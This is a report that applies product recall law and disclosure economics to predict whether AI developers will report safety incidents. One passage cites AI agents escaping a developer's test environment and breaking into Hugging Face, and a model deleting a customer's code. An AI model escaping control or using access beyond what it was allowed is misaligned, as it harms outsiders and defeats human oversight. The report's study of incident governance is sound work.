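# What product recall evidence predicts about AI developers disclosing safety incidents

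## Product recalls, reporting duties and AI incidents

A product recall is an action by a manufacturer or regulator to repair, replace, refund or withdraw a potentially unsafe product that customers have already bought. Recalls cover cars, medical devices, food, toys and household appliances. Before many recalls, someone inside the company knew about a hazard that the public didn't know about, and the company had to decide whether, when and how fully to disclose it. Economists and management scholars have studied these decisions for decades. AI developers now face the same kind of decision when one of their models misbehaves.

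In *Product Recall* (2024), Astvansh, Antia and Tellis reviewed marketing research on recalls and found it concentrated on cars, food and consumer goods, with little on drugs or medical devices. They found no marketing study that used data from regulators in Europe, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. Much of what scholars know about recalls therefore concerns firms under American rules, and the findings are hard to understand without knowing those rules.

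### What "disclosure" covers

A firm that discloses a hazard has decided how hard to look for faults. After finding one, it has decided whether and when to tell the regulator, what to tell the public, and whether to fix the product or take it off the market.

A company can make one of these decisions without making the others. A toy company can report a hazard to its regulator without its customers hearing about it, because the law generally forbids the regulator to publish the report. A carmaker may have to write to owners about a fault months before it has the parts to fix it. A medical device maker can correct a minor fault without reporting it, as long as the fault poses no risk to health and the company keeps a record. A company that never looks for faults has nothing to report to its regulator or customers.

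A firm's disclosure cost is what it loses through repairs, lost sales, lawsuits and reputational damage when it reveals a hazard. Researchers often estimate the part that falls on shareholders with an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return they would have expected without the news. A firm that hides a hazard also risks losses, which depend on the detection probability (the chance that the hazard comes to light anyway) and the concealment penalty (the extra loss the firm suffers if it is caught hiding the hazard).

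### Cars

Three federal agencies run the American recall systems most relevant here. Each enforces a reporting duty, a legal obligation to tell an authority about a hazard or incident within a set time, but the duties start at different moments.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, handles vehicles, tires and child car seats. Under the U.S. Code, a maker must notify the Secretary of Transportation, and the vehicle's owners and dealers, once it learns of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect relates to safety. NHTSA's implementing regulation, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), allows five working days from that decision.

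NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), a guide for the general reader, counts the five days from when the maker "knew or should have known" of the safety defect. This is stricter than the literal wording of the rule, which lets a firm postpone its duty by postponing its decision. The guide has no legal force, but the agency can investigate a firm it suspects of reporting late.

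Studies of time to recall also differ on when the clock starts. A study that counts from the opening of an investigation measures something quite different from one that counts from the firm's first awareness of the defect. For first awareness, researchers can use the defect awareness date, which the firm itself reports. Some documentation supports that date, because the five-day report must include a chronology of the main events behind the firm's decision, with the dates on which warranty claims and field reports arrived. However, the firm also writes the chronology, so it is not an independent check on the date.

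After filing, the maker has 60 days to write to owners and must offer a free remedy. If it refuses to recall, the Secretary can order a recall, but only after hearing the maker's case that no safety defect exists. The maker can challenge the order in federal court, where the agency carries the burden of proof, according to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*.

### Household goods

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers most other products people use at home, at school or in recreation. The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) requires manufacturers, distributors and retailers to "immediately inform" the Commission when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

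A firm's duty to report to the CPSC begins when it receives information, rather than when it makes a decision, as under the vehicle statute. The CPSC's guidance for businesses interprets the requirement to report "immediately" as within 24 hours. A firm that is truly uncertain may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the Commission presumes that the firm knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found, so investigating slowly gives it no legal advantage. The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. The agency advises firms "when in doubt, report", and those that fail to report can face civil and criminal penalties. Congress raised the civil penalties in 2008.

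Filing a report does not commit a firm to corrective action, and the CPSC says many reports lead to none. The CPSC can publish a report only if it files a complaint against the product, reaches a settlement, issues a health or safety finding, or has the manufacturer's consent. If it concludes after a hearing that the hazard is substantial, it can order the firm to stop distribution, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund the product.

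### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate recall procedures for food, tobacco and devices. For devices it asks for two kinds of report, one of which concerns events. The rule headed *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* gives a manufacturer 30 calendar days to report information suggesting that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again, so the rule also covers near misses. According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the deadline is five working days when an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

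The other report covers what the firm does about a fault. Under the rules described in FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a maker that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report it within ten working days of starting. The agency can order a recall but seldom does. It must first find a reasonable probability that the device would cause serious harm or death. It then orders the firm to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. After giving the firm a chance to contest that order, the agency may extend it to a full recall.

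One exclusion in the device rules matters for AI. If a device has never left the maker's direct control, pulling it back counts as a "stock recovery", which the maker need not report.

### How voluntary a voluntary recall is

A voluntary recall is one that the maker starts before a regulator has opened an investigation or ordered a recall. By most official accounts, nearly all recalls are voluntary, and the FDA describes almost every device recall this way. But the FDA defines a recall as covering only products that it considers illegal and would go to court over, for example to seize them. It calls a recall an alternative to going to court, so the firm's choice is limited. When the FDA (1994) proposed rules for ordering device recalls, it said that its power to order them had already helped it get several risky devices removed promptly.

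Car recalls show the same pattern. NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls in 2019 but needed only 88 formal investigations. It attributed the gap largely to informal discussions after which makers "elected" to recall. The comparison is rough because some recalls concern breaches of federal standards, which a different office investigates. The agency's booklet for owners gives a rosier account, in which makers decide on most recalls before NHTSA gets involved.

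Both accounts may be partly right, and the official labels are not enough to decide between them. NHTSA calls a recall "influenced" when the maker acts at the agency's urging during or after an investigation. If the agency presses a maker in a meeting when no investigation is open, the resulting recall still counts as voluntary. Any count of voluntary recalls therefore includes some made under agency pressure, and is best read as an upper limit on how often firms come forward unprompted.

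### Incidents involving AI models

In this report, an AI safety incident is an event in which a model's behavior causes harm, or breaches a safeguard in a way that could have caused harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) instead counts every event that caused harm or could have. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use and finds that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the European Union's AI Act require actual harm, while several incident databases also accept near misses. State laws in California, New York and Illinois use a narrower term, "critical safety incident", for what a frontier developer (roughly, a company that trains the most capable models) must report.

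Who gets hurt and where the model was at the time matter a good deal for predicting disclosure. If a company buys access to a released model and the model deletes the company's code, one of the cases that Wei and Heim list, the company knows what happened and which product did it. It can complain, sue or tell a journalist. If a model instead gets out of a developer's internal test environment and into a stranger's computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim may notice an intruder without knowing that it was an AI model, let alone whose. The developer may be the only party able to connect the intrusion to its model.

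Scholars have proposed adapting older recall and reporting systems to AI. Some ethicists would use "recall" for any step that keeps people from using a faulty AI system, temporarily or permanently. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), proposed adverse event reporting like that long used for drugs and medical devices, with mandatory reports for a narrow class of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser ones. Wei and Heim, who studied nine safety-critical industries, argued that learning from incidents and punishing those responsible may need separate systems, since people who fear a fine are less willing to report.

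Most recall concepts have a recognizable counterpart in AI, though few fit exactly.

| Product recalls | AI models | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | A tendency in the model, or a gap in its safeguards, that can lead to harm | The behavior may appear only in some settings |
| Injury or malfunction | Safety incident | Definitions disagree about near misses |
| Defect awareness date | The day staff first learned of the behavior | An automated monitor may have flagged it before anyone looked |
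| Report to the regulator | Report to a state or national authority | The duties are new and cover few kinds of event |
| Letter to owners | Notice to users and injured outsiders, or a public incident report | The developer may not know whom to write to |
| Repair | A new safeguard or further training | Users need not do anything, or even know |
| Withdrawal | Rollback: withdrawing a deployed model or update and restoring an earlier version | Downloaded copies stay where they are |
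| Time to recall | Time from a stated starting point to the rollback, or to the public report | These two dates can lie far apart |
| Recall cluster: one firm's recall and those of other firms that follow closely | A run of disclosures by several developers | The developers may have found the same problem independently |
| Stock recovery | Stopping or changing a model before release | The model may already have done harm |

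### Where the comparison strains

A rollback can be quick and cheap. A carmaker has to trace owners through state registration records, write to them and persuade them to visit a dealer, and no federal law obliges them to go. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can restore the earlier version for everyone at once. This removes a large part of the disclosure cost, and on that ground alone one would expect developers to act faster than carmakers. But the carmaker cannot repair the cars without telling their owners, whereas the developer can repair the model and tell nobody. A fast fix is thus weak evidence of openness. (Not every rollback is cheap, either. Customers may have built products on the version that disappears.)

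Outsiders also have less access to evidence about AI incidents than about vehicle defects. NHTSA receives more than 6,000 complaints a month, and manufacturers regularly send it data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims under a system that grew out of the TREAD Act of 2000. Its investigators can also consult crash databases, insurance records and vehicle auction sites. For an AI model, the best record of what happened is often the developer's own logs, which outsiders can see only if the developer lets them. Gailmard and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's chief executive, whose public warning about biosecurity risks relied on internal studies that the company had not released.

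Developers do not detect every incident themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Production incidents are a broader category than safety incidents, but the figure suggests that users will expose a fair share of the faults in released models. Because users have no access to models that are still in internal testing, the probability of detection is likely to be much lower for incidents there, unless the victim investigates or an employee talks.

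AI models, like cars, can harm people who didn't buy them. A car can hit a pedestrian, and Hugging Face was attacked by agents it had not bought. A crash usually leaves a car at the scene, but an outsider harmed by an AI model may have no product to inspect and no warranty to claim on, and won't be on any customer list.

Finally, an incident may involve a model that was never sold. The vehicle regulation applies to products that have gone "beyond the direct control of the manufacturer", the consumer product statute applies to goods "distributed in commerce", and the device rules exempt stock recoveries, which are recoveries of devices that were never marketed or never left the manufacturer's control. These limits make sense for brakes and infusion pumps, which rarely injure outsiders before they leave the factory. But a model with an internet connection can harm outsiders while it is still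 being tested, and a duty with the same limits would not require its developer to report the harm.

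## Economic models of whether a firm reveals a hazard

A firm that expects to get away with hiding a known hazard has a reason to keep quiet, even if the law requires disclosure. In the simplest economic models, the firm weighs the cost of coming forward against the risk of getting caught. Other models address how customers interpret a firm's silence, and whether a duty to disclose discourages firms from looking for hazards.

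### The basic choice

*Do multinationals discriminate?* (Geng and Shi, 2024), a working paper on why carmakers recall fewer cars in China than in the United States, uses a simple model. A carmaker knows that one of its cars has a defect and can either recall the car or cover up the defect.

If a firm recalls a defective product, it pays for the repairs and loses some sales because buyers learn of the hazard. Call this total L, the disclosure cost. If the firm covers up the defect, the regulator or customers find it anyway with probability q, the detection probability. The firm then has to recall the product after all, so it bears L plus a concealment penalty, K. With probability 1 − q, nobody finds out and the firm loses nothing.

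Revealing the defect therefore costs L for certain, while hiding it costs q(L + K) on average. A firm that cares only about expected profit reveals the defect when

q(L + K) > L

Subtracting qL from both sides gives

qK > (1 − q)L

The left side is the firm's expected penalty for hiding the defect. The right side is its expected saving, which is the disclosure cost times the chance of escaping that cost.

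Suppose the disclosure cost L is 100. The penalty K needed to make the firm disclose rises steeply as the probability of detection q falls. K must exceed 25 if q is 0.8, 100 if q is 0.5, 400 if q is 0.2, and 1,900 if q is 0.05. In principle a legislature can make up for poor detection with heavy penalties, but a firm can't pay more than it owns, and courts may be reluctant to impose very large fines.

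A higher q or K always makes disclosure more attractive. A higher L makes it less attractive as long as the firm has some chance of escaping detection. If customers react more strongly to news of a defect, L rises, and Geng and Shi show that the firm then has more reason to hide the defect. A more dangerous defect could make disclosure more or less attractive. It would lose the firm more sales if revealed, but customers are also more likely to notice it, which raises q.

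Geng and Shi describe customers punishing a firm for the cover-up as well as for the defect, but their equations have no separate term for this, so K has to include the lost trust as well as the fine. They also calculate q by adding the regulator's chance of finding the defect to the customers' chance, which double-counts the cases in which both would find it. If each had an independent chance of 0.3, the combined chance would be 0.51, not 0.6. The inequality still holds, but putting numbers into it requires the correct combined chance.

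The model's omissions matter more. In the model, the firm knows for certain that the defect exists, whereas real firms often have only a handful of complaints and a suspicion. The regulator doesn't react to what the firm does. The firm also chooses only once, so it can't wait a few months to see whether the complaints stop. In an early draft on corporate disclosure, Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) criticized the standard models for this last omission, since a manager deciding whether to release one piece of news must also consider what she may learn later. Waiting also increases L, because a carmaker that keeps selling a defective car will have more cars to recall if the defect comes out.

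### When the firm is unsure and the regulator can respond

Geng and Shi simplified the model in *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020), which includes both an uncertain firm and a regulator that makes its own choices. After Toyota and General Motors hid deadly defects from the American regulator, Cho and his coauthors asked whether the regulator's own publicity had made hiding more attractive.

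When the American regulator, NHTSA, opens an investigation, it announces this on its website and describes the suspected defect. The British regulator, the Driver & Vehicle Standards Agency, tells the public only after it has investigated and concluded that a defect exists. Its officials told Cho and colleagues that manufacturers cooperate more readily if the agency doesn't publicize every suspicion, since some turn out to be false.

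In the model, the maker first receives a private signal, such as warranty claims or internal test results, that its car is defective. The signal may be wrong, but the law requires the maker to report it. If the maker does so, the regulator decides whether to investigate at once. The regulator is assumed to choose whatever is best for society, counting the maker's profits, the benefit to consumers and the cost of the investigation. If the maker stays silent, customers' complaints may still prompt an investigation later, especially if the defect is more harmful. If an investigation confirms the defect, the maker must recall every car sold so far and compensate those harmed. It also pays a penalty if the regulator discovers that it hid the signal.

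The model by Cho and colleagues separates the discovery of a hazard from the discovery that the firm had known about it, which the basic inequality treats as one event. Using values they chose to represent Toyota's defect, in which cars accelerated without warning, a real defect has a 25% chance of prompting a later investigation, and that investigation has a 20% chance of exposing the cover-up. The maker therefore has only a 5% chance of paying the penalty.

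The American version of the model differs from the British one only in that buyers hear about an investigation while it is under way, and some of them then decide not to buy. The table shows the cases in which the maker hides its signal.

| Chance that the defect exists | Low expected harm | Moderate expected harm | High expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Neither country | Both countries | Neither country |
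| Moderate | Neither country | UK only | US only |
| Low | Neither country | UK only | Neither country |

When a defect would do little harm, makers report it because they expect the regulator to do nothing, so reporting has no downside and protects them from the penalty. Under both policies, they hide defects that probably exist and would do moderate harm. These are serious enough that the regulator would investigate at once if it heard of them, but mild enough that complaints may never prompt an investigation. Makers in both countries report a very harmful defect that almost certainly exists, because it will probably become known anyway.

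The most worrying cell combines high harm with a moderate chance that the defect exists, because only the American maker hides there. A version of the basic inequality shows why. Suppose disclosure costs 100, made up of 20 in sales lost during a public investigation and 80 for a recall. The firm loses the 20 even if the alarm is false, but pays the 80 only if the defect is real. Let q be 0.3 and K be 400. If the firm is certain of the defect, revealing it costs 100 and hiding it costs 150 on average (0.3 × 500), so the firm reveals it. If the defect has only a one-in-five chance of being real, revealing it costs 36 on average (20 + 0.2 × 80) and hiding it costs 30 (0.2 × 150), so the firm hides it. A confidential investigation avoids the 20 in lost sales. Revealing the suspected defect then costs 16 on average and hiding it costs 28.8 (0.2 × 0.3 × 480), so the firm reveals it.

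In the model, an American maker's decision to disclose depends on how reliable its signal of a defect is, while a British maker's doesn't. British disclosure is confidential, so every cost depends on the defect being real. Doubt about the defect therefore lowers the expected costs of disclosing and of staying silent by the same proportion, which doesn't change the firm's choice. American disclosure is public, and the publicity adds a cost that the firm bears even if the alarm is false.

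With numbers based on Toyota's case, the model predicts that British makers hide some defects with an expected harm of up to $112 per car. American makers hide some with an expected harm of up to $152 when the signal is fairly reliable. Cho and colleagues put the expected harm of Toyota's defect at $125, which falls between the two. They also point out that most of the recent high-profile cover-ups came to light in the United States rather than in Britain. This is weak support for the model, because a cover-up becomes high-profile only after somebody exposes it, and American prosecutors may be better at exposing them.

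The paper makes four recommendations. Two would keep every investigation public. The regulator could assign more staff to the most dangerous suspected defects, to shorten the time that sales suffer, and it could tell the public how likely each suspected defect is to be real, for example with a red, orange and yellow scale. In the Toyota example, American makers hide defects with an expected harm of up to $227, but if buyers correctly judged the chance that the defect was real, makers would hide only those with an expected harm of up to $165. The other two would allow some secrecy. The regulator could keep investigations confidential only when the suspected harm is large, or it could keep the preliminary phase confidential and announce only the full engineering analysis that sometimes follows.

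Cho and colleagues also find that confidentiality is usually better for society, except where the harm and the recall cost are both very high. Their measure of welfare counts injuries as a monetary cost to the maker or to customers and weighs them against sales and profits. A policy can therefore score better even if it leaves more people hurt. If only harm to consumers is counted, either policy can be better, depending on the case.

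The model also assumes that an announcement changes only whether people buy the car, so it leaves out a benefit to existing owners, who can stop driving it when they hear of an investigation.

### Silence as bad news

Another line of theory suggests that firms might disclose hazards without any regulator. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are inside and may stay silent but may not lie. If the seller stays silent, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. Likewise, the buyer takes any vague statement to mean the lowest number consistent with it, so the seller does best by giving the exact number.

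Paul Milgrom made a similar argument the same year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) lays it out for a group of firms. The firm with the best news discloses it. The audience now knows that no silent firm has the best news, so the firm with the second-best news gains by disclosing too, and so on. Economists call this unravelling. Applied to hazards, it would leave only the makers of the most dangerous products silent, and everyone would infer the danger from their silence.

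The argument holds only if disclosure is cheap and easy to verify, and the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the last condition in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, a laboratory experiment with 324 participants in the main sessions. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The other player guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, and the second earned more when it was more accurate.

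In an experiment where players drew a number and chose whether to reveal it to a guesser, about 95% of those who drew a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those who drew a 2 did not. Staying silent helped them, because guessers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high. Play settled into full unravelling, where players reveal every number except the lowest, only when participants switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Car buyers seldom get such quick feedback about what a manufacturer left out.

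Even a perfectly skeptical audience can fail to force disclosure if it isn't sure that the firm knows anything. Economists associate this idea with *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye 1985), which set out to explain why managers withhold news whose release would move the share price without harming the business. In Grossman's example, the buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples in the box. If some sellers haven't counted, a silent seller may simply not know the number, so one who knows the box is almost empty can stay silent and pass for one who hasn't counted.

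An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that a product's harm is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, that half of all firms have tested their product and know its harm, and that customers can't tell which firms have tested. Firms that have tested disclose when their product's harm is lower than customers would assume from silence. Customers' assumptions match firms' behavior at a cutoff of about 59, so the 41% of tested firms with the most harmful products stay silent. The cutoff rises to about 76 if 90% of firms have tested, and to about 91 if 99% have. All firms disclose only when customers are certain that every firm knows its product's harm.

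Companies' statements about AI risks fit this pattern. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to these risks, found that most don't publicly acknowledge any, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company that says nothing is managing its risks. Companies that do disclose get little credit and may attract criticism.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described in their securities filings. In 1,049 cases the company had not previously disclosed that type of risk, and it did so afterwards in only 9% of them. If investors read silence as bad news, a public incident should prompt more disclosure than that. But the study is only indirect evidence about how firms treat the incidents themselves, because it covers general types of risk and a company may think a reported incident is too small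 to interest its shareholders.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage looking

If firms don't disclose hazards voluntarily, a legislature can require them to disclose what they know. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) showed in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* that this requirement can backfire, because a firm can avoid having to disclose a hazard by not looking for it.

In one economic model, a firm doesn't know how harmful its product is but can pay to find out. It publishes only good results if disclosure is voluntary, but must publish all results if disclosure is compulsory. Suppose the product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the firm earns 100 if customers know it is safe, 20 if they know it is dangerous, and 55 if they know nobody has tested it. Under compulsory disclosure, a firm that tests earns 60 on average before the cost of the test, and one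 that doesn't earns 55, so the firm would pay up to 5 for the test.

If disclosure is voluntary, customers are suspicious of silence, so a silent firm earns, say, 45. A firm that tests earns 100 if the product is safe and stays silent, earning 45, if it is dangerous. It earns 72.5 on average, against 45 for a firm that never tests. The test is therefore worth 27.5, and a firm would pay 15 for it, which it would not do under compulsory disclosure. Testing is worth more under voluntary disclosure because the firm can withhold bad results and because customers' suspicion of silence reduces what it earns without testing.

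Polinsky and Shavell found that society can be better off under either compulsory or voluntary disclosure. Customers learn more of what firms have found when disclosure is compulsory. Voluntary disclosure leads firms to do more testing, but customers benefit from it only when the results are good. They could not find a simple condition for when each rule is better.

The result depends on three assumptions. The government must be able to find out, at least sometimes, whether a firm has the information, or a duty to disclose would have no force. Firms must be unable to prove that they haven't tested. And the government must be unable to dictate how much firms test. If it could dictate testing perfectly, the authors say, it should also require disclosure, since the duty could no longer discourage testing. American rules already require some tests. For example, bicycle makers must test their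 brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one.

Liability can change the conclusion. If a firm is liable only when it was careless, the conclusion holds, because in the model firms take enough care to avoid paying. If the firm must compensate every injured customer regardless of care, customers no longer mind the risk, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect. The firm still gains from testing, because it can use the results to estimate the compensation it will owe and set its price accordingly. The two rules are equivalent only if victims collect compensation, which someone who isn't a customer can't do if he can't tell whose AI model broke into his computers.

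Rewarding openness by lifting liability would not be enough either. According to Cho and colleagues, the economist Xinyu Hua found that firms may recall less often than they should even when a recall frees them from all further liability.

For safety incidents, the largest gap in Polinsky and Shavell's model is that the firm can't repair its product. Information only changes what customers buy and, in an extension, how carefully they use it. Real firms also test to find and fix faults, so they have a reason to test whether or not they must disclose the results. A duty to disclose should therefore most discourage investigations that would give the firm little besides bad news.

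A firm can also look for hazards without leaving a record. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) notes that lawyers commonly warn companies against describing dangers in writing, and argues that without documentation requirements, AI developers have an incentive to suppress such records. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that in cyber insurance, firms hide the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence, and predicts the same for AI. Both papers favor disclosure requirements, but the first would also require firms to document risks, which in effect regulates how much they learn. The Consumer Product Safety Commission does something similar by presuming that a firm knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found.

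### What the models predict for AI developers

The basic inequality assumes that a firm that hides a defect also leaves it unrepaired. An AI developer that can quietly repair its model pays for the repair whether or not it discloses the defect, so the repair cost no longer affects the decision. L then consists mostly of bad publicity, lawsuits and attention from regulators. A quiet repair also reduces q, because it prevents new victims who might complain. The economic models therefore predict that developers will often fix problems without announcing them.

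The chance of detection should affect disclosure more than the severity of the harm does. When a released model harms a paying customer, q is high, so even a modest K may be enough to make the developer disclose. But q is low when a model under internal test harms a stranger, and K then has to be many times L. Developers would probably disclose such incidents mainly when a victim has started to investigate, an employee may talk, or another company has found the same problem. If developers regularly report serious internal incidents that no outsider was likely to discover, either they fear a very large K or they care about something other than the costs in these models.

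The models treat q as fixed, but a developer can influence it by deciding how long to keep logs, who may read them and whether to give outsiders access. Heavier penalties for concealment could therefore lead some developers to keep fewer records instead of disclosing more. Neither Geng and Shi nor Cho and colleagues modeled this, but it follows from the same calculation.

To outsiders, a developer's silence could mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked, or that the developer is hiding something. Assessors working inside the company could make that silence more informative. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that no private auditor could establish what a firm knows, but an assessor with enough access to a developer's records might be able to. How much outsiders learn would depend largely on what the assessor may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes options ranging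 from complete secrecy to detailed public reports, and notes that under secrecy developers would face no public pressure to address serious concerns. One of its options lets developers correct errors and request redactions while the assessors keep editorial control.

Publicity is likely to discourage firms from reporting serious but uncertain incidents. AI developers will have many of these, because strange behavior in a test may reflect a real tendency of the AI system or a fault in the test. Cho and colleagues' reasoning implies that an authority would receive more of these reports if it promised confidentiality while it investigated. Confidentiality would also leave possible victims uninformed for longer. A large number of reports wouldn't prove that the reporting system was working, because in Cho and colleagues' economic model firms report most freely when they expect the regulator to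 do nothing.

Compulsory reporting is unlikely to stop developers from monitoring their models altogether, since they need to know how the models behave to sell them. It would probably most discourage work with little commercial value, such as searching old test logs for break-ins that no victim has noticed. Developers could comply with a duty to report incidents by not looking for them, so they would also need a duty to look.

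Developers may also hesitate to set a precedent. Jin and colleagues cite a model in which a firm withholds even good news because disclosing it would make later silence harder to explain. A developer considering its first public incident report faces the same problem, because readers will expect another report the next time something goes wrong. By the same logic, a developer that already publishes reports regularly has more to lose by stopping.

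## Which firms recall without being told to, and how quickly

Economic models predict that a firm will reveal a hazard if the fix is cheap or if the hazard would probably become known anyway. Recall records can be used to partly test this, because they show who started each recall and what it concerned, and give some idea of how long the firm took. Most of the research uses American car recalls because NHTSA publishes complaints, investigations and recalls.

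### Cheap repairs and weak firms

*Who Initiates Recalls and Who Cares?* (Rupp and Taylor, 2002) used 1980 to 1998 records for the six largest carmakers to study whether the maker or the government was more likely to start a recall. Makers tended to start the inexpensive ones. The government tended to start recalls that were larger and less hazardous, and that involved older models and financially weak firms.

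Rupp and Taylor use a model to explain why a safety regulator ends up with the less dangerous defects. In the model, a maker compares the cost of a recall with the cost of doing nothing. If it does nothing, it has to compensate everyone the defect injures, provided it is still in business by then. If it recalls the cars, it repairs those that owners bring in and owes nothing to owners who don't bring theirs in.

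The table applies this reasoning to invented numbers. An injury costs $100,000, and an ordinary defect has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing one, so the expected compensation is $100 per car. Half of the owners respond to a recall, or 60% if the defect is twice as dangerous.

| Case | Cost of recall per car sold | Expected compensation per car sold | Does the maker recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 repair, sound firm | $75 | $100 | Yes |
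| $250 repair, sound firm | $125 | $100 | No |
| $150 repair, firm with a 60% chance of survival | $75 | $60 | No |
| $250 repair, sound firm, defect twice as dangerous | $150 | $200 | Yes |

Before it can make this comparison, the maker has to pay for an engineering study to learn how dangerous the defect is and what the repair would cost. It will pay only if it thinks a recall is likely to be worthwhile, so makers study the models with the worst safety records and the cheapest likely repairs. A regulator with a small budget does best to study the models that makers neglect, which have middling safety records, expensive repairs or a maker close to bankruptcy. Makers also leave old cars to the regulator, because the cars will soon be scrapped and repairing them would save little compensation.

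Polinsky and Shavell argued that firms may avoid looking for hazards because they would have to disclose what they found. In Rupp and Taylor's model, firms don't investigate a problem if they would be unwilling to fix it.

The weakest part of the study is its measure of danger, because Rupp and Taylor had very incomplete data on the safety records of the recalled cars. Some recalls that they attribute to manufacturers may also have followed informal pressure from NHTSA. Their model assumes that every injured owner gets compensation, so firms in the model cannot hide anything. The finding about cheap repairs is therefore better evidence of when firms are willing to fix a defect than of when they are willing to admit one.

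### How long firms take

*Safety hazard and time to recall* (Hora, Bapuji and Roth, 2011) studied more than 500 American toy recalls from 1993 to 2008 and measured time to recall from the date the toy first went on sale. Delays were longer for preventive recalls, which a firm makes before anyone has been hurt, than for recalls that followed an injury. They were also longer for design flaws, such as small parts that come off, than for manufacturing faults, such as lead paint.

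The time from first sale to recall doesn't show whether a firm was slow to notice a hazard or noticed it and stalled. A laboratory test can detect lead paint, but a loose button eye may look harmless until a child swallows it. A toy that has hurt nobody after years on sale is also probably less dangerous than one that injured a child in its first month, so lower urgency may partly explain why preventive recalls take longer.

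Two of the three researchers later studied a larger sample, in work led by Etayankara Muralidharan that MacEwan University (2021) presented as advice to consumers. According to Canadian Manufacturing's *Parents should do research on toy recalls before buying Christmas gifts*, they examined 833 recalls by 445 firms from 1988 to 2018, and the type of flaw again affected how long firms took to recall a product. Toy companies generally design their own products but almost always pay someone else to make them, so they can blame a supplier for bad paint but not for a bad design.

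*Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert, Jayachandran, Kalaignanam and Swartz, 2017) examined 381 car investigations from 1999 to 2012. It measured the time to recall from the day NHTSA opened its investigation, so the firms were already under investigation and none of the recalls was voluntary in the strict sense. Makers took longer to recall cars with more severe problems, but severity added less delay if the brand had a reputation for reliability or had recently been through other severe recalls.

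*Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls* (Vath, 2017) reports that the researchers expected severe problems to bring faster recalls but found the opposite. Jayachandran suggested two reasons. Nobody inside the firm wants to take responsibility for a serious problem, so information about it spreads poorly. Serious problems also take more investigation, to find the cause and to check that the repair works. The data can't fully separate reluctance from diligence. The brand results point somewhat toward reluctance, because a difficult engineering problem should be difficult for any brand, but reliable brands may simply have better engineers.

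The way researchers choose cases could also explain part of the link between severity and delay. In *Unveiling Regulatory Operations*, Damavandi and Astvansh point out that research on regulators' investigations had looked almost exclusively at those that ended in a recall. Suppose NHTSA investigates ten minor defects and ten serious ones. Makers recall the cars with minor defects quickly in five cases, and the agency drops the other five after a year because they aren't worth pursuing. The agency pursues all ten serious defects until the makers recall the cars, quickly in five cases and after a year in the other five. Makers resisted just as often in both groups, but a researcher who looked only at recalls would conclude that makers take longer to recall cars with serious defects.

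To help others avoid this error, Damavandi and Astvansh collected every defect investigation that NHTSA opened or closed between January 2009 and May 2021, including those that did not lead to a recall. The data cover 628 openings and 577 closings, involving 187 manufacturers. They start when complaints reach the agency, so they still omit anything a maker knew before then.

### Whether delay pays

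Eilert and her coauthors found that the longer a firm took to recall, the more its share price fell. Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025), in *Recall Campaign Timing*, seem to have found the opposite. Using NHTSA data for 2010 to 2015, they found that firms benefited from recalling later than their competitors, although the benefit shrank with further delay.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of delay. Eilert's team measured how long a firm took to recall after its own investigation began, while Kumar and colleagues measured whether it recalled later than competitors that sold similar cars. A firm may lose by delaying after its own investigation begins and still gain by recalling after a rival. That would help explain why one carmaker's recall tends to set off a cluster of others. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) describes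 this pattern.

How quickly a firm recalls may also depend on when it discovers the defect. *Before It's Too Late* models a maker whose sales start slowly, peak and then fade, and tests the results on car industry data. The maker is more inclined to delay a recall if it notices the defect early in the product's life, even though waiting adds to the eventual repair bill. Most of its sales are still ahead, so it has more to lose from bad news.

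### Complaints or the regulator

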